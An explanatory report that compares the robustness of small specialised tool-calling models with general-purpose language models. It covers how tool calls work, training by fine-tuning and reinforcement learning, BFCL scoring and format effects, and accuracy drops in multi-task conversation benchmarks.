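# How robust are specialised tool-calling models compared with general-purpose models?

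## What are specialised and general-purpose tool-calling models, and what does robustness mean here?

A language model only produces text, so it can't by itself look up today's weather, read a customer's account or switch on a lamp. With tool calling, also known as function calling, the model writes a request in a fixed, machine-readable form, and an ordinary program carries it out. Developers can use a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT, for which calling tools is one skill among many, or a model (usually a much smaller one) trained for little else. The small specialised models are cheap and fast, some of them run on a phone, and on a single clear request several perform about as well as general models many times their size. It is harder to say whether they still do in longer or messier conversations, and a single overall score isn't enough to tell.

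### One tool call from start to finish

Google's developer tutorial *Full function calling sequence with FunctionGemma* shows a complete call by FunctionGemma, a very small specialised model. The developer first writes a description of a tool named `get_current_weather`, with a one-line explanation that it gets the current weather in a place. The tool takes a required `location` and an optional `unit`, which can be celsius or fahrenheit. A note specifies that the location should be a city and state, such as "San Francisco, CA" or "Tokyo, JP". The model receives this description and a standing instruction that it can call functions, followed by the user's request for the current weather in Tokyo.

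Without the markers that surround it, the model's reply is this:

`get_current_weather{location: Tokyo, Japan}`

The weather function has not run yet. The developer's program first has to extract the tool's name and the argument (the value for an input) from that line and check them. It then runs the function, which returns a temperature of 15 and the word "sunny". In the tutorial, the function is a dummy that returns those two values for any city. The program adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, and the model now writes an ordinary sentence saying that Tokyo is sunny, at 15 degrees Celsius.

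Four decisions sit inside this small exchange, and a model can get one wrong while getting the other three right.

The model has to decide whether to call a tool at all. Microsoft's guide *Use the functions tool* lists this decision as a separate step before the call. A request for a joke doesn't need a weather tool. If a request needs a tool that isn't on the list, the model should decline, which researchers call irrelevance detection. If the right tool is available but the user has forgotten to name a city, the model should ask for one. By default, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, the model can make zero, one or several calls. Developers can also force a call or rule calls out, which takes the decision away from the model.

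The model must then choose a tool, which is trivial in the Tokyo example because the list has only one. Real lists are longer, and OpenAI suggests, as a soft target, keeping them under 20 tools at the start of a turn. Two tools on a list can also look much alike, and *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma* (Ji, 2026) addresses how a model chooses between seemingly similar functions.

In the Tokyo example, the note called for an argument something like "Tokyo, JP", but the model wrote "Tokyo, Japan". The dummy function accepts this, but a stricter weather service might reject the call, and a test that compares answers character by character would mark it wrong. OpenAI offers a strict mode that prevents some argument errors by making every call conform to the tool's schema, the formal specification of its inputs. A schema of this kind only constrains the form of an argument, so a call with "Kyoto"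 in place of "Tokyo" would still pass.

Last, the model has to respond to the result by answering the user, making another call, or handling an error message. In the tutorial, the returned temperature is 15, with no unit. The function's code defaults to Celsius, but the text the model receives includes no default unit, so the model was guessing when it wrote "degrees Celsius". The guess was correct, but it would have been wrong if the tool had returned Fahrenheit.

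### Two kinds of model, and a blurred line between them

In this report, a specialised model is one trained mainly for tool calling. Most are existing general models that their makers fine-tuned, that is, trained further on a narrower set of examples. A general-purpose model is a chat or reasoning model that can also call tools. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the 24 models they tested in *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* along these lines. Their specialised group contained ToolACE, watt-tool-8b, xLAM-7b, gorilla-openfunctions-v2 and the Hammer2.1 series. Their general group contained closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and open ones such as DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and the Qwen2.5 series.

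The number after a model's name usually gives its size in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so 8b means eight billion. Specialised models range widely in size. Cactus' *Needle 2*, the developer's page, describes a model with 45 million parameters that fits on a watch or a microcontroller. FunctionGemma has 270 million. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, introduced models of 1.5, 4 and 7 billion. Salesforce's *Llama xLAM 2 8b fc r*, the page for one member of the xLAM-2 family, lists five sizes from 1 to 70 billion. Specialised models need not be small, nor general-purpose models large, but the comparison that attracts most attention is between a small specialist and a large generalist, which differ in both size and specialisation.

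A cleaner comparison is between a specialised model and its base counterpart, meaning either the general model its makers started from or the instruction-tuned version of the same size. For example, Salesforce built the 70-billion-parameter xLAM-2 on Llama and compares it with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. FunctionGemma's counterpart is Gemma 3 270M. Needle 2 has no counterpart because Cactus trained it from scratch.

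The line between the two classes was never sharp and has become less so. OpenAI inserts tool descriptions into the prompt in a syntax its models have seen in training, and its examples use its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so a general model of this kind has also had a good deal of tool training. Google documents function calling for the general Gemma 4 as well as for FunctionGemma. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August, is harder to classify. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta optimised it for local agents and function calling, among other things, but that its later training also covered general, reasoning and coding work, so it counts as general-purpose by the definition above. KDnuggets' *5 Small Language Models for Agentic Tool Calling* lists five compact open models with built-in structured tool calling, so a developer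 who wants a small model no longer has to choose a specialist.

Specialised models can also have general abilities. Salesforce says that xLAM models keep the abilities of the models they came from, and Google's launch announcement, *FunctionGemma* (2025), advertises a model that can summarise results for a human reader as well as produce calls. The two classes differ in the main purpose of their training, which is a matter of degree.

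Developers are still working on specialised models in 2026. Google released FunctionGemma in December 2025, then published Ji's guide and a demonstration tool for further tuning in January. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026), a September paper, examines how much extra training data alone can improve the same model. Needle 2 was also released in 2026. *OculusMind ToolCall 8B v1*, from a small developer, is a fine-tune of a Mistral model whose version number suggests it dates from December 2025. The developer's own model card reports that it makes better single calls than the base model, but does no better over several turns and is less likely to decline. Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, describes a preprint in which researchers from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for tool selection, which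 is only one part of tool calling.

Some specialised models are older. Salesforce calls xLAM-2 its new series, but the latest papers cited on its page are from 2025. Age matters when reading the evidence, because much of it concerns older models of both kinds. The specialised models that Yu and colleagues tested go back to work published in 2024, and the GPT-4o and o1 versions in the same test date from November and December of that year.

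Makers don't always present a specialist as a replacement for a general model. Google recommends FunctionGemma to developers who have a defined set of actions (lights, media, navigation) and are ready to fine-tune it again on their own data. It suggests passing harder requests to a model such as Gemma 3 27B, which is a hundred times larger.

### Three senses of robustness

Robustness, loosely, is a model's ability to keep performing well when conditions get worse. The tool-calling literature covers at least three kinds of worse conditions, and a model can cope with one kind but fail badly on another.

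Yu and colleagues use robustness to mean stability across several tasks. Each of their test conversations contains one to four tasks, which they call "missions", and every task after the first depends in some way on what came before. Suppose the user who asked about Tokyo goes on to write "and Osaka?" The tool list is the same and the words are plain, but the model has to carry over the subject of the previous request to understand this one. The user might then say thank you, which needs no call, and then ask for something that takes two tools in sequence, so the model has to switch between kinds of action as well as remember earlier turns. These difficulties arise in ordinary conversation, without added noise or trickery.

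A model is stable under perturbation if its answer survives a controlled change to the material it works from, which can be the request, the list of tools, their descriptions or the results that come back. *Small Models, Big Tasks* (Kavathekar, Donakanti and colleagues, 2025) tests one of the simplest versions of this. It adds a string of random letters, digits and symbols to the user's request and runs the test on five models of 1.3 to 3.8 billion parameters. The paper calls this prompt injection, a term that more often refers to hidden hostile instructions, but the string contains no instructions. This is a useful but fairly mild test of whether a model can ignore meaningless text, and a model that passes may still fail when a request is reworded or a tool result is broken.

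The third sense of robustness is transfer to unfamiliar tools, which Lin and colleagues built Hammer to address. They found that specialised models did well on some benchmarks and poorly on others, and traced much of the difference to the names of functions and their inputs. A model trained on a function called `fetch_data` that read from a company database may later pick any function with that name, even one that does a different job. Similarly, if `timeout` was a whole number of seconds in the training examples, the model may still supply a bare number when a new tool requires the text "10s". In both cases, the model relies on the name even though the tool's description makes the requirement clear.

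To check this, Lin and colleagues replaced the names in an existing test with random strings and left the descriptions intact. A small xLAM model's accuracy fell sharply, and Hammer's fell much less. This experiment could go under either of the last two headings, since scrambling the names perturbs the test and also makes every tool look new. Here, perturbation means that researchers alter one test and compare the two versions, and transfer means that they move a model to different tools or a different benchmark.

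Declining a call when no tool fits is relevant to all three. A model that calls a tool anyway has wrongly decided to make a call at all, which is its first decision. This can happen as easily in the fourth task of a conversation as in a single request with an altered tool list.

### Accuracy in the hard setting, or the size of the drop?

Two models tested in both an easy and a hard setting can be compared by absolute accuracy in the hard setting or by robustness drop. Robustness drop is a model's clean accuracy (its score on the undisturbed or easier version) minus its accuracy in the hard setting. Both measures are reasonable, and they can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The figures below are invented.

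| Invented model | Single requests | Four-task conversations | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, specialised | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Beta, general | 65% | 50% | 15 points |

Beta loses half as much as Alpha, so by the drop Beta is the more robust model. Yet anybody who has to run one of them on four-task conversations should take Alpha, which gets ten more tasks right in every hundred. The reason is plain once the terms are written out. With $C$ for clean accuracy, $H$ for accuracy in the hard setting and $D = C - H$ for the drop,

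$$H_{\text{Alpha}} - H_{\text{Beta}} = (C_{\text{Alpha}} - C_{\text{Beta}}) - (D_{\text{Alpha}} - D_{\text{Beta}}).$$

Alpha starts 25 points ahead but loses 15 more points than the other model, so it finishes 10 points ahead. The two rankings disagree whenever a model's initial lead is larger than its extra loss. If Alpha had fallen to 45%, its extra loss of 30 points would have exceeded its initial lead, and it would have come second in both rankings.

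When two models have the same clean score, comparing their drops gives the same ranking as comparing their final scores, because the one that drops further also finishes lower. This is roughly the case when a small specialist matches a large general model on single requests. A specialist usually starts higher than its base counterpart, since fine-tuning is supposed to raise the clean score. It may show a bigger drop simply because it started higher, so that comparison needs both the drop and the final score.

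A small drop can mislead too, because a model that is right 5% of the time can't lose more than five points. Kavathekar and colleagues report only a slight decline when they add the random characters and describe the models as generally robust, but they also find that the models struggle to keep to the required output format in the first place. Expressing the drop as a share of the clean score partly fixes this, though it can reverse the models' order again. For example, a fall from 90% to 72% is larger in points than a fall from 40% to 28%, but smaller as a proportion (20% against 30%).

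Someone choosing a model for a product cares about its accuracy in the conditions the product will meet. The drop in accuracy is more relevant to whether a training method makes models brittle, provided the clean scores are reported with it. The drop is also the noisier measure. Yu and colleagues have 256 test conversations for each number of tasks, and a score of 60% on 256 independent cases has a standard error of about three percentage points. A drop combines the uncertainty of two such scores, so a difference of a few points between two models' drops may well be chance.

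## How do small specialised models match much larger models on single requests?

Developers fine-tune most specialised models on thousands of examples, each with a request, a list of tools and the correct call. Real tool calls are expensive to collect and label, so developers now usually have a large general model write the examples. Much of what the small model learns is therefore the large model's skill at one task, calling tools.

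### The training recipe

Developers first need tool descriptions. Salesforce's xLAM work draws on a pipeline called APIGen, whose published training set contains 60,000 requests. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), who reused the set, count 3,673 tools in 21 categories. All are working programs, so developers can test a call by running it. ToolACE, another widely used method, relies on synthetic tool descriptions, which are more varied but have no real service to test calls against.

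The next step is to write requests and reference calls for those tools. *GENESISFUNC* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for this, one playing the user and the other the assistant. For each conversation, another copy picks a few tools that fit together and adds distractors, some closely related and some not. The pipeline varies the calls by filling in a random selection of the optional arguments. A judge model then keeps the best of four candidate conversations. Some examples are deliberately unsolvable, with mismatched tools or invalid values, to teach the model being trained to notice such problems.

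Xu and colleagues then run fixed rules over each conversation to catch malformed calls, and use GPT-4o to judge whether the calls do what the user wanted. They send the doubtful cases, about 5% of the total, to human reviewers, who needed only about 15 hours. They estimate that fewer than 5% of examples were still wrong after the automatic checks, and that over 80% of those errors were in the arguments rather than the choice of tool.

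Verifying training data measurably improves small models' scores. Hao and colleagues had a reasoning model add explanations to the xLAM examples, then had the same model check the results, discarding or repairing the bad ones. They trained three small models on each version of the data, uncleaned and cleaned, and tested them on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), the standard test of tool calling. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 76.9% with no extra training, 78.7% after training on the uncleaned data and 81.9% after training on the cleaned data. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, fell from 68.2% to 67.4% after training on the uncleaned data but rose to 73.0% after training on the cleaned data.

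The last step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate the reference calls. If $q$ is the request, $T$ the tool list and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the tokens (short pieces of text) of the reference answer, training adjusts the model's parameters $\phi$ to reduce

$$L(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\phi(s_t \mid q, T, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}).$$

The model is trained to give each next token of the reference answer a high probability. Every token has equal weight, so when the answer includes long written-out reasoning, the reasoning counts for much more than the call. In Hao and colleagues' data, the reasoning averages 351 tokens and the call only 31, so the call carries about 8% of the weight. Hao and colleagues gave the two parts separate, adjustable weights and added a round of training on the model's own corrected outputs. Together these changes raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's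 score from 81.9% to 83.7%.

In *Granite-Function Calling Model*, Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues at IBM (2024) reused existing data to train Granite-20B-FunctionCalling, which is larger than most specialised models. They started with about 160,000 examples from five public datasets, added a sixth dataset, and rewrote the same material as seven different exercises. For a request to find a hairdresser in San Francisco, check the weather and book a haircut, the model must produce the full sequence of calls in one exercise, only the function names in another, and the next function in a partial sequence in a third. The other exercises cover picking out argument values, repeating one function with different inputs, feeding one function's output into the next, and replying in ordinary language. Practising the parts separately is meant to reduce mistakes when the model does the whole task.

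### Rewarding correct names and arguments

Training by imitation penalises any departure from the reference, including harmless ones. If the reference puts the city before the temperature unit, a model that writes them the other way round is penalised for an equally good call. Reinforcement learning (RL) avoids this by letting the model write its own answers and rewarding them based on their results.

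ToolRL, a 2025 training recipe, rewards an answer for having the required format and for how closely its calls match the reference, with separate credit for tool names, parameter names and values. Suppose the reference calls `get_current_weather` for Tokyo in celsius. An answer with the right tool and city but "fahrenheit" loses only part of the reward, while one that calls a restaurant finder loses nearly all of it. Partial credit matters early in training, when few answers are entirely right and an all-or-nothing reward would give the model little to learn from.

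The training method must then turn rewards into changes in the model. Xu and colleagues, who also tried RL with rewards for format and correctness, used a common method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same request, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_k$, and the method gives answer $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}{\text{sd}(r_1, \dots, r_k)}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and the others less likely.

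The gains from ToolRL have been uneven. In Hao and colleagues' comparison, it raised Qwen2.5-7B from 77.0% to 80.5% on BFCL but lowered Llama 3.2 3B from 68.2% to 65.6%. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a version built on the newer Qwen3-8B beat its base model by only half a point.

### How BFCL marks a single call

Most of BFCL's single-request marking happens without running the call. The scorer parses the model's output into a syntax tree, a diagram of its structure with the function's name at the top and each argument on a branch below. It then compares the tree with a reference answer and with the tool's specification, as *LoopTool* (2025) describes. The order of the arguments and the spacing make no difference, but types do, according to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026). So these two calls count as the same:

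`get_current_weather(location="Tokyo, JP", unit="celsius")`

`get_current_weather(unit="celsius", location="Tokyo, JP")`

If a forecast tool requires a whole number of days, `days=3` passes but `days="3"` fails, because the quotation marks turn the number into text. "Tokyo, Japan" passes only if the reference answer allows that spelling. The scorer also runs the call for some items.

The main categories differ in how many tools are available and how many calls the request needs. "Simple" items have one tool and need one call. "Multiple" items have several tools, one of which is right. "Parallel" items need several calls to the same tool, such as looking up the weather in two cities. "Parallel multiple" items need several calls and a choice of tools. Irrelevance items test whether the model declines to call a tool when none fits.

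The first version of BFCL used expert-curated requests, mostly in Python with some Java, JavaScript and SQL. The second, from August 2024, added a "live" set of tools and requests contributed by users, which are messier and often ambiguous. The third, a month later, added conversations of several turns, scored by checking the state of a simulated system after each turn, for instance whether a file has ended up in the right folder. *LoopTool* counts 3,951 single-turn and 1,000 multi-turn cases in this version. Gorilla, the Berkeley project behind BFCL, announced the fourth in July 2025, adding web search, memory and a check on sensitivity to format. Because overall BFCL scores from 2024 and 2026 measure quite different things, the comparisons below use only the single-turn parts.

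### Where specialists stood, and where they stand now

Abdelaziz and colleagues reported in 2024 that IBM's Granite-20B-FunctionCalling ranked fourth on BFCL and first among open models. It matched or beat Llama 3 70B, a general model more than three times its size.

By the spring of 2025 a model of 8 billion parameters could do about as well as GPT-4o. Hao and colleagues give these accuracies, in per cent, with BFCL's official scoring script:

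| Model | Type | Curated requests | User-contributed requests | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 86.8 | 78.9 | 82.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General | 85.1 | 62.7 | 73.9 |
| ToolACE-8B | Specialised | 87.5 | 78.6 | 82.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base of ToolACE-8B | 84.2 | 61.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with ToolRL | Specialised | 86.2 | 74.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Its base | 86.5 | 67.4 | 77.0 |
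| xLAM-2-8b | Specialised | 84.4 | 66.9 | 75.7 |

(The overall figure is the average of the other two for every model except ToolACE-8B, whose halves average 83.1, not 82.6. One of its three numbers must be a slip, and it decides whether the model finished just behind GPT-4o or just ahead.)

On the curated requests, all seven models score within about three points of each other. Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model with no specialist training, scores level with GPT-4o, so a small model doesn't need specialisation to match a much larger one on these requests.

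The models differ more on user-contributed requests than on curated ones. ToolACE-8B beats its base model by 17.5 points on the user-contributed requests, compared with 3.3 on the curated ones, and all of ToolRL's benefit to Qwen2.5-7B also comes from the user-contributed requests. Specialist training seems to help most when requests are untidy, but it doesn't guarantee parity with larger models. xLAM-2-8b scored seven points below GPT-4o and slightly below Qwen2.5-7B, which had no specialist training.

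The evidence for 2026 is more scattered. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their synthetic conversations and compared it with other models on BFCL's four call-making categories. Averaged across the curated and user-contributed halves, their specialist scored 88.6%, ahead of ToolACE-8B at 85.9% and the general Qwen3-32B at 85.5%. The base Qwen3-8B scored 83.2% and GPT-4o 77.2%. The specialist's lead is inflated because Xu and colleagues took all their training tools from BFCL's evaluation set. They acknowledge this and call BFCL their in-domain test. On ACEBench, another benchmark, GPT-4o led their model by 85.1% to 78.6%.

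Their comparison also lacks the newest general models. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 general models, released between November 2024 and July 2026, on 309 single-turn BFCL items. With ordinary tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 86.4%, GPT-4o scored 81.9% and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.2%, each with a margin of error of four or five points. These results give no sign that general models have pulled away from specialists on this kind of test since 2025, but the evidence is indirect because the study included no specialists and used its own scorer. Together, the two studies suggest at most that specialists are still competitive on single requests, not that they are ahead.

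GPT-5.6 Sol probably understands a request for the weather at least as well as GPT-4o does. Patel and colleagues also tested the models on the same tasks but let them make the calls by writing a short Python script. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 82.8%, while GPT-4o's fell to 55.0%, largely because GPT-4o wrote the code for a line break where it needed an actual one.

### How much of the gain is format?

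A specialised model might therefore score well because it has learned to choose tools better, or because it has learned to write its answers in the form the scorer requires. Chen, Chen and Kong (2026), in *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling*, tried to separate these explanations. They changed the prompt and did no fine-tuning, so their results apply to specialised models only by analogy.

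Chen and colleagues gave eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, 300 BFCL items. In one condition the prompt included a "skill", a page of advice that GPT-4o had distilled from the largest model's successful answers. In another it included only a short note on format, which said to put the function's name under the key `name` and its inputs under `arguments`. They also scored the same answers in two ways. The standard scorer rejects a call that uses `function_name` in place of `name`, even if the function and every input are right. The "canonical" scorer treats such labels as equivalent but still rejects a wrong tool or a missing argument.

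The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy with no added text | Full skill | Full skill, canonical scoring | Format note only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.7% | +17.7 | +17.7 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | +11.3 | +3.7 | +21.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3% | −11.7 | −1.0 | +15.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77.7% | −11.3 | −13.0 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.7% | −4.0 | −4.0 | +1.3 |

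Of Qwen3-8B's 11.3-point gain, 7.6 points disappear when the labels are treated as equivalent, so about two-thirds of the gain came from labels alone. The remaining 3.7 points aren't clearly due to better judgement either, since the bare format note helped this model more than the full page of advice. Qwen3-14B's score, by contrast, fell sharply with the advice, mostly because correct calls now used the label `function_name`.

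The share of the gain due to format varies by model. With Llama 3.1 70B, the format note raised accuracy from 22.3% to 87.3%, and about nine-tenths of that gain disappeared when the scorer accepted other labels. With Qwen3-1.7B, none of the skill's gain disappeared. Chen and colleagues don't give an overall share. They report that format accounts for 71% of the variation between eight models in how much a format prompt helped them, which is not the same as 71% of the gain.

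Qwen3-1.7B appears to have learned a procedure, because it kept almost all of its gain when the researchers removed every mention of format from the advice. But the gain was specific to the original page of advice. When another model wrote new advice from a balanced mix of good and bad answers, Qwen3-1.7B's gain shrank from 17.7 points to 3.3, and Qwen3-8B's gain became a loss of 7.7 points.

Fine-tuning teaches a format far more effectively than a note in the prompt. Abdelaziz and colleagues, for example, converted all of Granite's training calls to the same two labels, `name` and `arguments`. A base model that has to guess the labels will lose to such a specialist for reasons that have little to do with choosing tools. Knowing the format can't explain every published gain, however. When Chen and colleagues used BFCL's official prompt, which spells out the format, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B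 scored close to the maximum on curated items without any advice. When the prompt is that explicit, a specialist gains much less from knowing the format, so an advantage over its base is better evidence of skill. The effect of format on fine-tuned models still needs a direct test that applies both scorers to a specialist and its base.

### What a high single-turn score establishes

A high score shows that, when a request contains the necessary information, the model can usually choose the right tool, fill in the arguments with the right types and write the call in a form that a program can read. If the score includes irrelevance items, it also covers some of the cases in which the model should not call a tool. Chen and colleagues rightly count correct formatting as a useful engineering skill, since a program can't act on a call that it can't parse. These skills may be most of what a phone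 assistant with a fixed set of actions and short commands needs.

It also shows that none of this requires a very large model. This matters for cost, though on BFCL's curated items it also holds for small general models.

A syntax-tree comparison checks only the call a model writes, before any tool has returned a result, so it doesn't measure how the model reads that result, recovers from an error or uses the result two turns later. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models excelled at single-turn calls, while memory, decisions that depend on changing circumstances, and reasoning over many steps remained open problems.

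## What happens when one conversation contains several tasks?

BFCL's single-turn items put everything the model needs into one message. In real conversations, people often follow up with a request that only makes sense given the previous answer. Peijie Yu and colleagues at Tencent have tested specialised and general-purpose models on such conversations in three papers. Almost every model loses much of its accuracy between the first task and the fourth. The specialised models lose more than the leading closed general models, but about as much as the open general models.

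### Conversations made of linked tasks

Multi-Mission Tool Bench, the earliest of the three tests, came out in April 2025. Yu and colleagues wrote 1,024 test conversations, 256 for each number of tasks from one to four. Each task requires one of four responses: a single tool call, several tool calls, a question to the user about a missing input, or a plain reply with no tool. Four tasks therefore have $4^4 = 256$ possible sequences of responses, and the test covers all of them, along with the 64 sequences for three tasks and the 16 for two. By the same count, the third version of BFCL covers 39.7% of the possible sequences, and only 15.7% of its tasks depend on earlier ones.

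The code repository for *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, the latest of the three papers, gives an example of a task that depends on an earlier one. A user asks for the five latest anime wallpapers, gets a numbered list, and then asks, "Who is the uploader of the third wallpaper?" The model has to find the third wallpaper's ID in its earlier answer and pass it to a different tool.

Yu and colleagues produced the conversations by having one language model play five roles: the user, a planner, the tools, the assistant and a checker. Human experts then chose among the candidate requests and rewrote them. The model simulated the tool results without calling real services.

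Testing every order of tasks equally helps find weaknesses but doesn't reflect how people talk. A quarter of the tasks need a clarifying question and another quarter need no tool, regardless of the proportions in real use. The scores therefore compare models on a fixed mixture of tasks and don't predict how often an assistant would be right in a product.

### Scoring a task that has several right answers

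A task that needs several tools can often be done correctly in more than one way, so comparing the model's calls with a single reference would mark some correct answers wrong. Yu and colleagues list every valid sequence of calls in advance and check the model's calls against all of them.

In their example, a user wants a presentation about the year's most popular film. There are four tools. "Create" makes an empty presentation, "rank" returns the most popular films, "details" looks up one film, and "slides" turns the details into slides. "Details" needs the result of "rank", and "slides" needs the results of "create" and "details". Human experts mark these dependencies.

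A program then works out the sequences. At each step it finds the tools whose requirements are already met and tries every combination of them, since a model can make independent calls at the same time. With $k$ tools ready, there are $2^k - 1$ possible next steps. At the start, "create" and "rank" are both ready, so the model can call either one or both. Following every branch to the end gives five valid sequences:

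| Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| create + rank | details | slides | |
| rank | create + details | slides | |
| create | rank | details | slides |
| rank | create | details | slides |
| rank | details | create | slides |

Suppose the model calls "rank" first. This is valid and rules out the two sequences that begin with "create", alone or together with "rank", which leaves three. If the model then calls "create" by itself, only the fourth row is left, so it must call "details" and then "slides". Calling "slides" too early would match no remaining sequence, and the task would count as failed.

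A model that follows the fourth row to the end completes the task correctly, but takes four steps when three would have been enough. The researchers therefore report an optimal path rate, the share of tasks that the model completes in the fewest possible steps. They also report accomplished progress, which gives partial credit for the valid steps a model completes before it goes wrong. The main accuracy figure reflects neither measure, and a model that makes a wrong call and then recovers gets no credit under it.

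### The first evidence that specialists decline faster

Yu and colleagues chose seven of the better models, four general and three specialised, and plotted their accuracy by number of tasks. The specialised models did about as well as the stronger general ones on a single task, but their accuracy fell faster as the number of tasks grew. They were also less consistent when the same tasks came in a different order. The most accurate and most consistent model was o1, a reasoning model. Yu and colleagues present these comparisons as charts, but the group's second paper gives numbers.

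*C³-Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 49 models on 256 one-task conversations and 768 conversations of two to four tasks. It scored only the last task in each conversation and tested each model in two conditions. In one, the model saw the earlier requests and final answers but not the tool calls behind them. In the other, it also saw those calls and their results. In the wallpaper example, a model in the first condition would see the numbered list but not the call that fetched it.

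The table gives percentage accuracy on the last task for eight of the 19 models with printed results. A one-task conversation has no earlier calls to hide or show, so its two figures should come from identical tests.

| Model | Type | One task, both runs | Four tasks, earlier calls hidden | Four tasks, earlier calls shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE2-8B | Specialised | 72.3 / 72.3 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
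| xLAM-2-32B | Specialised | 72.7 / 69.5 | 32.0 | 38.7 |
| Watt-8B | Specialised | 68.8 / 68.8 | 30.5 | 35.5 |
| Hammer2.1-7B | Specialised | 62.1 / 61.7 | 31.3 | 38.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | General | 75.8 / 78.1 | 45.3 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | General | 73.8 / 72.7 | 38.7 | 45.7 |
| o1 | General | 69.1 / 69.5 | 40.6 | 48.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | General | 70.3 / 67.6 | 29.7 | 38.3 |

The two runs on one-task conversations differ by up to three points, which gives a rough idea of how much a score can move by chance.

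Yu and colleagues conclude that specialised models suffer the sharpest drop of any group, followed by general models that answer without reasoning first, but not every model fits this ranking. With earlier calls hidden, xLAM-2-32B fits it well, beating o1 by more than three points in conversations with one task and trailing it by almost nine in those with four. Mistral Large 2, a general model, loses as many points as xLAM-2-32B, about 41. ToolACE2-8B, a specialist, loses 32 points, fewer than GPT-4o's 35.

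Across all conversations of two to four tasks, all 19 models are more accurate when the input includes the earlier calls. GPT-4o rises from 43.5% to 49.0% and Watt-8B from 35.0% to 40.6%. Some applications leave out old calls to keep the input short and the replies fast, and these results suggest that doing so reduces accuracy.

### Accuracy from the first task to the fourth

The third test, WildToolBench, covers the most models. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 57 models on 256 conversations of four tasks each. No model got all four tasks right in more than 15% of the conversations.

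The table shows the percentage accuracy at each task position for the 16 models that the researchers chose for their main comparison. The last two columns, calculated from the researchers' figures, show the drop from the first task to the fourth in percentage points and the share kept, which is fourth-task accuracy divided by first-task accuracy.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Drop | Share kept |
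|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Specialised** | | | | | | |
| ToolACE2-8B | 72.3 | 59.4 | 46.9 | 39.8 | 32.4 | 55% |
| Watt-8B | 68.8 | 47.3 | 39.1 | 35.5 | 33.2 | 52% |
| xLAM-2-70B | 64.1 | 51.6 | 42.6 | 36.7 | 27.3 | 57% |
| Hammer2.1-7B | 61.7 | 46.9 | 40.6 | 38.3 | 23.4 | 62% |
| **General, open** | | | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4 | 53.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 | 35.2 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2 | 54.3 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 30.5 | 59% |
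| GLM-4.5 | 70.7 | 60.2 | 50.8 | 42.6 | 28.1 | 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 68.8 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 40.2 | 28.5 | 59% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 62.5 | 52.7 | 46.5 | 38.7 | 23.8 | 62% |
| **General, closed** | | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 78.1 | 63.7 | 52.0 | 50.4 | 27.7 | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 55.1 | 46.1 | 45.7 | 27.0 | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.1 | 57.8 | 52.7 | 44.5 | 26.6 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3 | 56.6 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 25.8 | 63% |
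| o1 | 69.5 | 60.9 | 55.9 | 48.8 | 20.7 | 70% |
| Grok-4 | 63.7 | 52.3 | 43.0 | 41.4 | 22.3 | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 62.1 | 50.0 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 23.0 | 63% |

From the first task to the fourth, the four specialists' average score falls from 66.7% to 37.6%, a drop of 29.1 points. The average for the five open general models falls from 70.3% to 41.1%, a drop of 29.2 points, and the average for the seven closed general models falls from 69.6% to 44.9%, a drop of 24.7 points. In this table, the specialists' scores drop no more than those of the open general models, though they are a few points lower on both the first and fourth tasks.

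The results for individual specialised and general-purpose models overlap. DeepSeek-V3 has the largest drop in the table and keeps a smaller share of its accuracy than three of the four specialists. Hammer2.1-7B keeps about as large a share as Qwen3-32B and a larger share than the other four open general models. Every closed model in the table keeps a larger share than any specialist.

These shares have a standard error of roughly five percentage points, so most of the differences between neighbouring models could be due to chance. The gap between the specialists and the closed models is more consistent, but there are only four specialists, and the researchers chose these 16 models for their strong results.

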